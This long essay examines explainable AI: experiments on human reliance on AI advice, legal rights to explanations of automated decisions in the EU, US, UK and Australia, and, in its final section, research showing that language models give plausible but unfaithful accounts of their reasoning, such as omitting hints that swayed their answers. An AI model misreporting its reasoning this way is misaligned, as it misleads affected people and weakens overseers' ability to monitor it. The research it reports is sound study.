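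The experiment is better evidence about explanations. Without them, people switched their answer in 30% of the cases where the advice would have corrected them and 28% of those where it misled them, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. With highlighted words as explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%. The increase in correct switching was of borderline statistical significance. Accuracy also changed more favourably in the group with explanations, but the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The benefit is small, and people do little better than chance at this task to begin with.

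Buijsman also relies on *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, for which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to pick candidates for interview by mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could check their choices against the candidates' test scores. Some recruiters worked alone, while others got recommendations from a system they knew was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time.

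Both Dell'Acqua and Buijsman report that recruiters did worse with the 85% system than with the 75% one, but the evidence for this is weak. Recruiters working alone made the right decision 72.3% of the time. The 85% system raised this by about two percentage points and the 75% system by about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05) on a second measure that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence. On average, recruiters with AI help did better than those without it.

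The results on effort are clearer. Unaided recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% system spent nine or ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% system spent no longer than unaided recruiters. This fits Dell'Acqua's theory that people pay less attention when they expect a system to be right.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same figures that the employer would have got better predictions by leaving out the recruiters, who were right only about 74% of the time when using the 85% system. Collins also notes that the instructions praised this system more warmly, so recruiters may have been responding to the wording as well as the number. The experiment did not test explanations, so it cannot show that they would have helped.

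Other studies support Buijsman's general point about reliance. In one, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, those using GPT-4 did 40% better at developing new products but 23% worse on a business problem for which the model lacked context. A short training session made performance on the business problem even worse.

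These findings show that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the final decisions. They don't settle whether an organisation should explain the system to its reviewers or remove the reviewers. Removing them is easiest to defend for a task like Dell'Acqua's, where a test score provides the right answer. Real employers seldom have such a score, and they may need people to notice facts missing from the system's input.

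Buijsman's other argument from results is that organisations need explanations to correct mistakes over time. Someone who objects to the reasoning behind a decision has to know what that reasoning was, and a developer who knows why a system failed may be able to fix the cause. Some failures are obvious from the outside, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, but subtler faults are harder to diagnose. Buijsman admits that hoping for precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers often have little choice but to retrain the model.

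### Do explanations help reviewers?

Much of the evidence goes against Buijsman here, as he acknowledges. He cites four studies in which showing people feature attributions or counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve their reliance on a system or their overall performance. In some studies, people given explanations were also no better at predicting what the system would do next. Buijsman infers that the explanations did not make people understand the system, so little can be learned from the studies about what real understanding would achieve. He may be right, but then a duty to explain systems to reviewers would require explanations that developers mostly cannot yet provide.

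Newer research is no more encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language and found that they increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 when it broke its advice into parts. But participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference.

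*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources or when the incorrect explanations contradicted themselves. The links and contradictions gave readers something to check, whereas a fluent explanation may only sound competent.

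That may also be why some specially designed explanations have worked. Buijsman cites two studies in which explanations that made a system's answer easier to check reduced overreliance. In another study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, even after its accuracy fell. This suggests showing a loan officer the payment record beside the score for quick comparison, instead of adding a chart of Shapley values.

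Human reviewers may also benefit from knowing how well a system performs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews. Telling people how accurate the model was did more than heatmaps to help them recognise when to rely on it, presumably because heatmaps don't show how often its advice is right. Test results belong in a procedural explanation, so human reviewers have a use for one too.

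### Explaining the decision instead of the model

A doctor can explain a diagnosis by pointing to the patient's symptoms and test results, even if an opaque system first suggested it. Buijsman concludes that what matters is whether people can explain the final decision. An organisation may therefore use a model that nobody understands, as long as someone reaches and can justify the decision without depending on the model's answer. He gives three examples:

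- A system for suspected sepsis proposes possible diagnoses and recommends further tests. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results.
- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either saw a possible cancer, the woman had further tests.
- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims with a high enough score. An employee assesses all the others without AI help, so a person can explain every rejection.

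The invented lender could copy the insurer. Its model would approve everyone who scored at least 25, and an officer would decide the remaining applications under a written lending policy without seeing the scores. The refused applicant would get the officer's reasons, which are a procedural explanation. The lender could replace its formula with a far more complex model without making that explanation worse.

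The officer must actually have decided for those reasons. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations of a black box can help doctors justify decisions they make using it. But Babic and colleagues, as reported in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, stress that the system's output still comes from the black box. If a doctor simply accepts that output and borrows reasons from the approximation, the patient hears a justification that may have played no part in the decision.

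Buijsman's conclusion counts against systems whose output is the decision, or close to it, with a human there to agree or disagree, such as software that recommends refusing a loan, diagnoses a patient with sepsis or picks candidates for a recruiter to interview. He treats this as a strong reason to find another role for the system, not as an absolute ban. He accepts that if an opaque system still led to better decisions despite the problems with reviewers, the argument from results would no longer count against it. The arguments from self-advocacy and legitimacy would remain. In a 2025 review of the debate in medicine, Blackman similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

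A model can still influence a decision when it is kept out of the final step. If the sepsis system never suggests a rare disease, doctors may never test for it, and their explanation of the diagnosis will still look complete. If only the AI flagged a woman in breast screening, doctors can explain her eventual diagnosis well, but perhaps not why she had to come back. An officer who knows that the model approves all the strong applications may be suspicious of the rest, even without seeing their scores.

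The insurer's arrangement also works only if approving one person does not mean turning down another. An employer with a single vacancy cannot use it, because automatically choosing one candidate means rejecting all the others. The same is true of a waiting list for social housing, or a lender with a fixed sum to lend.

Where the arrangement is possible, it may still reduce accuracy. The lender's officers might refuse more people who would have repaid than the model would, and those people could fairly make London's complaint that they were losing out so that someone else could have an explanation. The lender would have trouble finding out how many there were, because it would have to lend to some of the applicants its officers wanted to refuse and wait to see who repaid.

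## Who has a legal right to which explanation?

A moral duty to explain does little for a borrower who is refused a loan unless a law enforces it. Several laws now give people a right to information about automated decisions, each under its own conditions. In the EU, what the borrower can demand depends on how much of the decision was automated, what kind of decision it was and, under the newest rules, when the software went on the market.

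### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

The broadest EU right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

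For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of its preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the binding articles required only general information about how a system works. One of their reasons was that Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which cover what organisations must disclose when they obtain someone's data, usually before there is any decision to explain.

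Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. On the narrower view, the invented lender could tell the refused applicant that it considers income, missed payments and time at an address. On the broader view, it would also have to explain why this applicant scored 16.

### Who made the decision?

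Another problem was that one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan. In the case behind the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, a German bank refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain, it supplied the score and a rough outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only informed the banks, which made the decisions.

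The EU's highest court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, people could have been left without an explanation, because the bank would have had to explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, would have had no duty to explain it.

The ruling does not cover every use of a score. If a loan officer treats the score as a minor factor and really considers the rest of the file, the decision may not be automated in the legal sense, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

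### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the dispute over explanations in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found that she was not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that anything it had not already told her was protected as a trade secret.

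The company had given CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the score came about. The company disclosed nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had complied.

CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose, and the expert listed:

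- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check this information, the expert wanted the company to add a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

CK had been told that her credit standing was very good, even though the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's explanation contradicted the facts, and asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

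### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned that people cannot fully use their right to contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The organisation must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

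The word "actually" means that the law requires a faithful explanation, one that describes how the result was really reached. Under the ISO standard, a justification counts as a reason even if it played no part in the result, and that would be very hard to reconcile with the Court's ruling. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the one it described to her, the company must also explain the difference.

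The Court ruled that an organisation cannot comply just by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining. The Court suggested that an organisation could, for example, comply by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

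The Court objected to complex formulas, but the invented lender's has only three terms, so sending it with the applicant's points beside it might well be acceptable. A table of Shapley values is closer to what the Court rejected, unless the lender also explains in plain words what the numbers compare.

The judgment leaves organisations a lot of freedom in choosing a counterfactual, and a true one may not reveal errors in the lender's records. The Court dealt with wrong data separately, under the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to their personal data so that they can check whether it is correct. A refused borrower should therefore ask for both the explanation and the records together.

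### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company can still object to disclosing a particular secret or other people's personal data, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Trade secrets can limit the explanation, but a company should not use them to withhold all information.

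This lets an independent party check an explanation while the model stays secret. For instance, a regulator examining the lender's secret formula could find a mistyped penalty. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin court decided the appeal without seeing how the developer weighed the factors. But the European procedure works only if somebody complains and the authority has staff who can understand the model.

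Enforcing the right can also be slow. CK won her case in 2019, then waited more than five years for this ruling, which did not end the dispute. The Court of Justice of the European Union only interprets EU law, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the Vienna court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her.

### The new right for borrowers

EU borrowers gained another right on 20 November 2026, when countries had to start applying the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225. Article 18 covers any assessment of a borrower's ability to repay that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

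Borrowers can ask the lender for human intervention. The lender must then clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It must also let borrowers give their own view and, if they ask, review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses a loan must promptly tell the borrower and, where relevant, disclose that it used automated processing and explain how to contest the result.

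An explanation of how the processing affected the decision should give the invented applicant the threshold of 25 as well as the score of 16. The right to a review is useful to someone with €40,000 in savings that the model never considered. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and does not apply to mortgages. Each country has to write it into national law, so the details can differ.

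### When does Article 86 apply?

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* extends the right to many other decisions. People can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the high-stakes uses in Annex III, including hiring and public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and no other EU law already provides the same right.

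The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, even if a human made the final choice. A rejected job applicant could therefore ask how the recruiter used the software's ranking and what else mattered. To answer, the employer would need to give both a technical and a procedural explanation.

It is unclear when this right begins. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and most rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then amended the Act to delay the main requirements for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

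The amendment moves Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new list of dates does not delay it. On the simplest reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But a deployer could raise two objections:

- The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the delayed Section 1. If no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, nobody can use a right that depends on that status.
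- The amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already in use before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced its model in 2025 might therefore never have to answer under Article 86.

According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption also covers units sold later, as long as a unit of the same type and model was already lawfully on the market and the design hasn't changed. A developer could therefore sell an old hiring tool to a new employer in 2028 without new obligations. However, developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

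People's rights will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, which can change many applicants' scores with little change to the software's design. If retraining does not count, two people refused by models of the same age and accuracy could have different rights because one lender redesigned its system and the other only retrained its model.

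The delay also postpones the deployer's duty to tell people that it has used a high-risk system in a decision about them (Section 3) and the developer's duty to give the deployer adequate instructions (Section 2). If Article 86 already applies, job applicants can demand an explanation of a system that the Act does not yet require anyone to tell them about. The employer would have to explain the decision without the instructions that should help it do so.

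Courts have begun to receive questions about Article 86. In November 2024 a court in Sofia referred a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel and a customer to the Court of Justice of the European Union (*Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). The law firm Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) summarises the Sofia court's questions, which include whether a customer can demand the algorithm, whether a court can order a company to hand over source code, and whether a judge has to carry out the human review.

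In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Adam Leon Smith (May 2026) counted two such cases and thought neither could succeed under Article 86 yet. Timing was only one of the problems. The reasoning about CK's phone contract suggests that source code would be a poor explanation for the Yettel customer, though it might still help an expert check an explanation.

### The Uber fine

Regulators can punish organisations without waiting for a lawsuit. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and could permanently shut out those whose ratings stayed low.

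The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights organisation took the complaints to France's data protection authority, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed such decisions first. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has made a final decision.

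The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22's restriction on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions, as Article 13 requires. It did not fine Uber for responding badly to a driver's request for an explanation, so the case does not settle how good an explanation has to be. But it gives other companies a strong reason to involve a human in such decisions. The fine came more than three years after the last incident, too late to help drivers who had needed the work, and the money does not go to them.

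### Information for deployers and regulators

The AI Act treats a deployer's need for information differently from a regulator's. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) distinguishes three duties to explain: technical documentation under Article 11, instructions for use under Articles 13 and 14, and explanations for affected people under Article 86. The first two fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. They apply even to a developer outside the EU if it puts its system on the EU market, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

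Suppose the invented lender buys its scoring model from a developer. The instructions for use should help the lender's staff use the model properly. They would cover:

- which loans the model is for
- how accurate it is, including for particular groups
- what data it needs
- how to interpret a score
- how an officer can overrule it.

The technical documentation is for the authorities that check whether the system complies with the Act. It would record what the developer trained the model to predict, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from, and the test results. The person in Hesse who asked what their flat had to do with their finances would be more likely to find an answer in this documentation than in the instructions. But the Act gives people no right to see it, and Article 86 entitles them only to a much shorter account of the decision.

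Both duties start in December 2027 for Annex III systems, with the same exemption for older ones. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can then get this documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems. The European Parliament and Council added in July that the supervising authority must respond without undue delay and can ask the developer or deployer for whatever is missing. An equality body investigating a hiring tool would need this help, because the explanation given to one rejected applicant is unlikely to reveal a pattern across thousands.

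Article 58 of the GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work, including information about models that process personal data.

### Information for the public

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has given people in the EU a right to know about some uses of AI, even when nobody is making a decision about them. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists what the article covers: systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots; artificial images, audio and text; emotion recognition and biometric categorisation; and deepfakes and text on matters of public interest. Developers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the required markings to their output. These duties help people recognise AI but do not require anyone to explain how it works.

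The AI Act also provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, most of it public. Developers must briefly describe each system's purpose, the information it uses and how it works. Public authorities must register their use of a system and summarise their assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. This summary would be more informative than the Dutch city's entry for its welfare tool, which recorded only that the city had done an assessment. The database depends on the same definition of a high-risk system as Article 86, so the delay also makes its start date uncertain.

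Some developers will have to disclose less than the Act originally required. A system used for a purpose listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk rules if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Its developer still has to register it and name the exception. But the July amendment removed the requirement to summarize briefly why the exception applies, so a journalist who doubts that a hiring tool does only narrow procedural work has less information for checking that claim.

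### American reasons and European explanations

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a complex model made the decision.

Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, a lender cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score, as in "You scored 16 and needed 25." The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, so a lender that named the missed payments to hide the role of a postcode would be breaking the law. But lenders do not have to explain why a factor counted against someone, or what would have changed the result. A lender giving a counterfactual explanation in Europe could tell the refused applicant how many years at an address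 would have been enough, but leave out other factors that mattered.

In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret, so it would remain if the bureau withdrew them. If a refusal relies on a credit report, another federal law requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

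Some states go further for other kinds of decision. Since July 2025, people in Minnesota have been able to question the result of automated profiling behind an important decision and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the organisation must also tell them what they could have done, and could do in future, to get a different decision. They can review the data and, if the data was wrong, have the decision reconsidered. The law largely exempts banks.

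From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses that use software in place of human judgment for significant decisions to notify people beforehand. People will also be able to ask about the system's logic and how the business used the output in their case.

### The UK and Australia

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, British organisations have generally been able to let software alone make significant decisions about people, without showing that a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has consented. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

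A decision counts as solely automated if no human had any meaningful involvement, so an applicant keeps their rights even if an officer clicks "confirm" without looking at the file. People in the UK still have the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the ruling on CK's phone contract but do not have to follow it.

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to describe some automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program makes a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or does something substantially and directly related to making it. The policy must list the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information the program uses. A journalist could use these policies to find out which banks use such software, but a borrower will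 not learn from them why a bank refused a loan.

### Can existing methods satisfy the law?

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods best fit the AI Act's three duties. They reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and selected ten methods that each appeared in at least ten surveys. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it includes irrelevant features, whether it gives similar answers for similar cases and how short its explanations are. One of the researchers, a legal expert, analysed which properties each part of the Act requires.

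For Article 86, the overall score is the average of three parts:

> S = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

Each part of the score is the average of the relevant ratings, divided by five. Resistance to deliberate manipulation counts half as much as stability, because they interpret the Act as requiring it only in part. SHAP received 5 for both aspects of faithfulness, 4 for both aspects of robustness and 3 for brevity, so its score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. The table applies the same formula to their ratings for three other methods, including DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals.

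| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for instructions for use (0.84) and technical documentation (0.76). This is odd, because Sovrano and colleagues describe the duties as very different. An affected person needs a short account of one decision after it happens, while technical documentation must give a complete and detailed account of the model in advance.

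This is probably because they rated only the information a method extracts from a model, not how someone presents it. They suggest using SHAP to find the important features, then adding counterfactuals or simple rules for people who need something easier. That may be sensible engineering, but a measure of compliance can't easily leave out presentation after the ruling on CK's phone contract, because the Court made intelligibility part of the right. SHAP's score of 0.8 would not help an applicant who receives "−12 for missed payments" understand the lender's reasons.

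The ratings also depend on judgment. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, which Sovrano and colleagues reviewed and changed in every case. No court or refused applicant judged the explanations. The score of 4 out of 5 for SHAP's resistance to manipulation seems generous, since other researchers have built discriminatory models that look harmless when explained with SHAP. The rankings stayed the same when Sovrano's team varied the importance of the legal requirements, but this did not test the effect of errors in the ratings. The team describes the scores as a guide to promising methods rather than as proof of compliance.

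### Explaining without the evidence

Under Article 86 and the Consumer Credit Directive, the organisation that made the decision has to explain it. If it bought the model or the score from another company, it may have only a number and a short list of reasons, which is not enough to apply even a perfect explanation method.

Suppose a credit bureau calculates the applicant's 16 points and a bank sets the threshold at 25. Each can explain its own part, but the bureau may not know the threshold and the bank may not know why an address earns any points. If the bank relied heavily on the score, the *SCHUFA* ruling lets the applicant ask the bureau directly for an explanation. But the applicant still has to know that the bureau was involved, write to both companies and combine their answers. The instructions for use required by the AI Act should eventually give deployers more information, though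 the law still allows developers to protect trade secrets. Until then, a bank can best protect itself by requiring the bureau, in their contract, to help with explanations.

The affected person has even less evidence. CK could not tell whether the explanation she received described her real assessment, and the Vienna court became suspicious only because the explanation contradicted the refusal. A false explanation that fitted the refusal might have gone unnoticed. The right to bring in a regulator or court is therefore at least as important as the right to a letter of explanation. This fits Stewart's review of legal cases, in which success was far more closely linked to access to evidence than to the quality of the organisation's explanation.

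An accurate technical explanation does not show that a decision was lawful. A lender might prove that its model deducted 16 points for missed payments, but the applicant could still object that the lender had no legal basis for an automated decision, used data it should have deleted, or discriminated against people in the applicant's position. The explanation may help the applicant make these arguments, but the lender needs legal reasons to answer them.

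The GDPR may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. In October 2026, EU member states agreed on their position for negotiations with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

The table lists the main rights and duties as of December 2026.

| Recipient | Content | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the EU subject to a fully automated decision | How the organisation actually used their data to reach the result | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 |
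| EU consumer seeking credit | Explanation of the assessment, and a human review | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
| Person in the EU affected by a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 (start date uncertain) |
| Deployer in the EU | Purpose, limits, accuracy and how to oversee the system | AI Act, Articles 13–14 (from December 2027) |
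| EU regulator | Design choices, data and test results | AI Act, Article 11 (from December 2027); GDPR, Article 58 |
| EU public | Notice of some AI uses and content; entries in a database | AI Act, Articles 50 and 49 (start of database duties uncertain) |
| Refused borrower in the US | Specific principal reasons | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B |
| Person in the UK subject to a fully automated decision | Information about the decision, and human intervention | UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 |
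| Australian public | Kinds of automated decisions and personal information used | Privacy Act (from 10 December 2026) |

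## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

The EU's highest court wants explanations that people can understand, and large language models are good at writing them. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on patterns learned from huge amounts of text. An employer could have a model assess a job application and then ask it why it rejected the applicant. The model could write a detailed page for an engineer, three plain sentences for the applicant and a summary for the public. It could also respond if the applicant asked why a friend with similar experience got an interview.

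A language model generates the reasons it states for a decision the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the decision. Asking the model for its reasons may therefore not give each audience an explanation it can use, even though it seems to.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to the reader, without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but changes its answer to wanting the credit when it is told that Jordan did it "secretly". A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy,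 but one that left it out could sound just as convincing.

People also give plausible but wrong reasons for their choices. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), participants confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices.

A language model can write its reasons before or after its answer. Only reasons written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can affect it, because the model generates each new token from the text so far. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems presented it as a way to make models interpretable. But a chain of thought can contribute to an answer and still omit other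 factors that affected it.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Even for a simple sum, a language model's description of its method can differ greatly from the method it actually used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Using mechanistic interpretability, they trained a more readable network to imitate the model's internal activity, then traced which parts influenced the answer.

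The trace showed two calculations running in parallel:

- One used rough sizes. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produced a sum near 92.
- The other used only the last digits. It combined 6 and 9 and produced a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation, in case the model had used a different method there, and found the same parts active.

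Because the trace came from an imitation of the model, Anthropic's researchers tested it by changing activity in the original. When they suppressed the parts representing a number that ends in 6, the rough estimate stayed mostly intact but the answer became 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the parts for 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92. The trace correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the exact digit.

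The same parts of the model that add last digits were active when it filled in the year of a journal's 36th volume. Replacing the part for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. It learned to add through a separate process of adjusting its parameters, and nothing made the explanation match the method.

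The school method is still a good explanation for a child checking homework, because it shows that 95 is correct and the child can repeat each step on paper. It would mislead an engineer investigating wrong sums, who might look for answers like 85, which come from forgetting to carry the 1. The trace suggests looking instead for answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit, such as 98.

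A model's false account of how it added two numbers does little harm, because anyone can check the sum. A job applicant has no comparable way to check a model's decision about whom to interview, and the employer can't rely on tracing the model's internal computation to find the real reasons. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from tracing on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

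### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers more often plant a known influence in a question and check whether it appears in the model's stated reasons. Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem this way in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The cues swayed the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

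In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice exam questions. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion and an answer that someone had supposedly obtained without permission. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still leave out what influenced the answer.

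Young then gave 498 questions with the same kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% of cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. The figures depend on who or what judges the text. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

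Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 uses such hints much less often than earlier models, which makes the test less informative. The post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues that the method remains mostly effective, and more recent results support that view. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer. All eleven chose a wrong answer more often when it appeared in the text around the question.

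One measure of unfaithfulness is the share of questions on which a model chose the answer a hint pointed to without mentioning the hint, minus the share on which it chose that answer with no hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

They also hid the wrong answer in a puzzle, such as an arithmetic expression that the model had to work out first. The rate at which models used the hint without mentioning it then fell to about chance for most models, and to 5 points above chance for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it nearly always mentioned them. This is probably because a model can do only limited computation for each token, so it has to write down the steps of a long calculation. The experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation that some models ignored the puzzles because they could not solve them.

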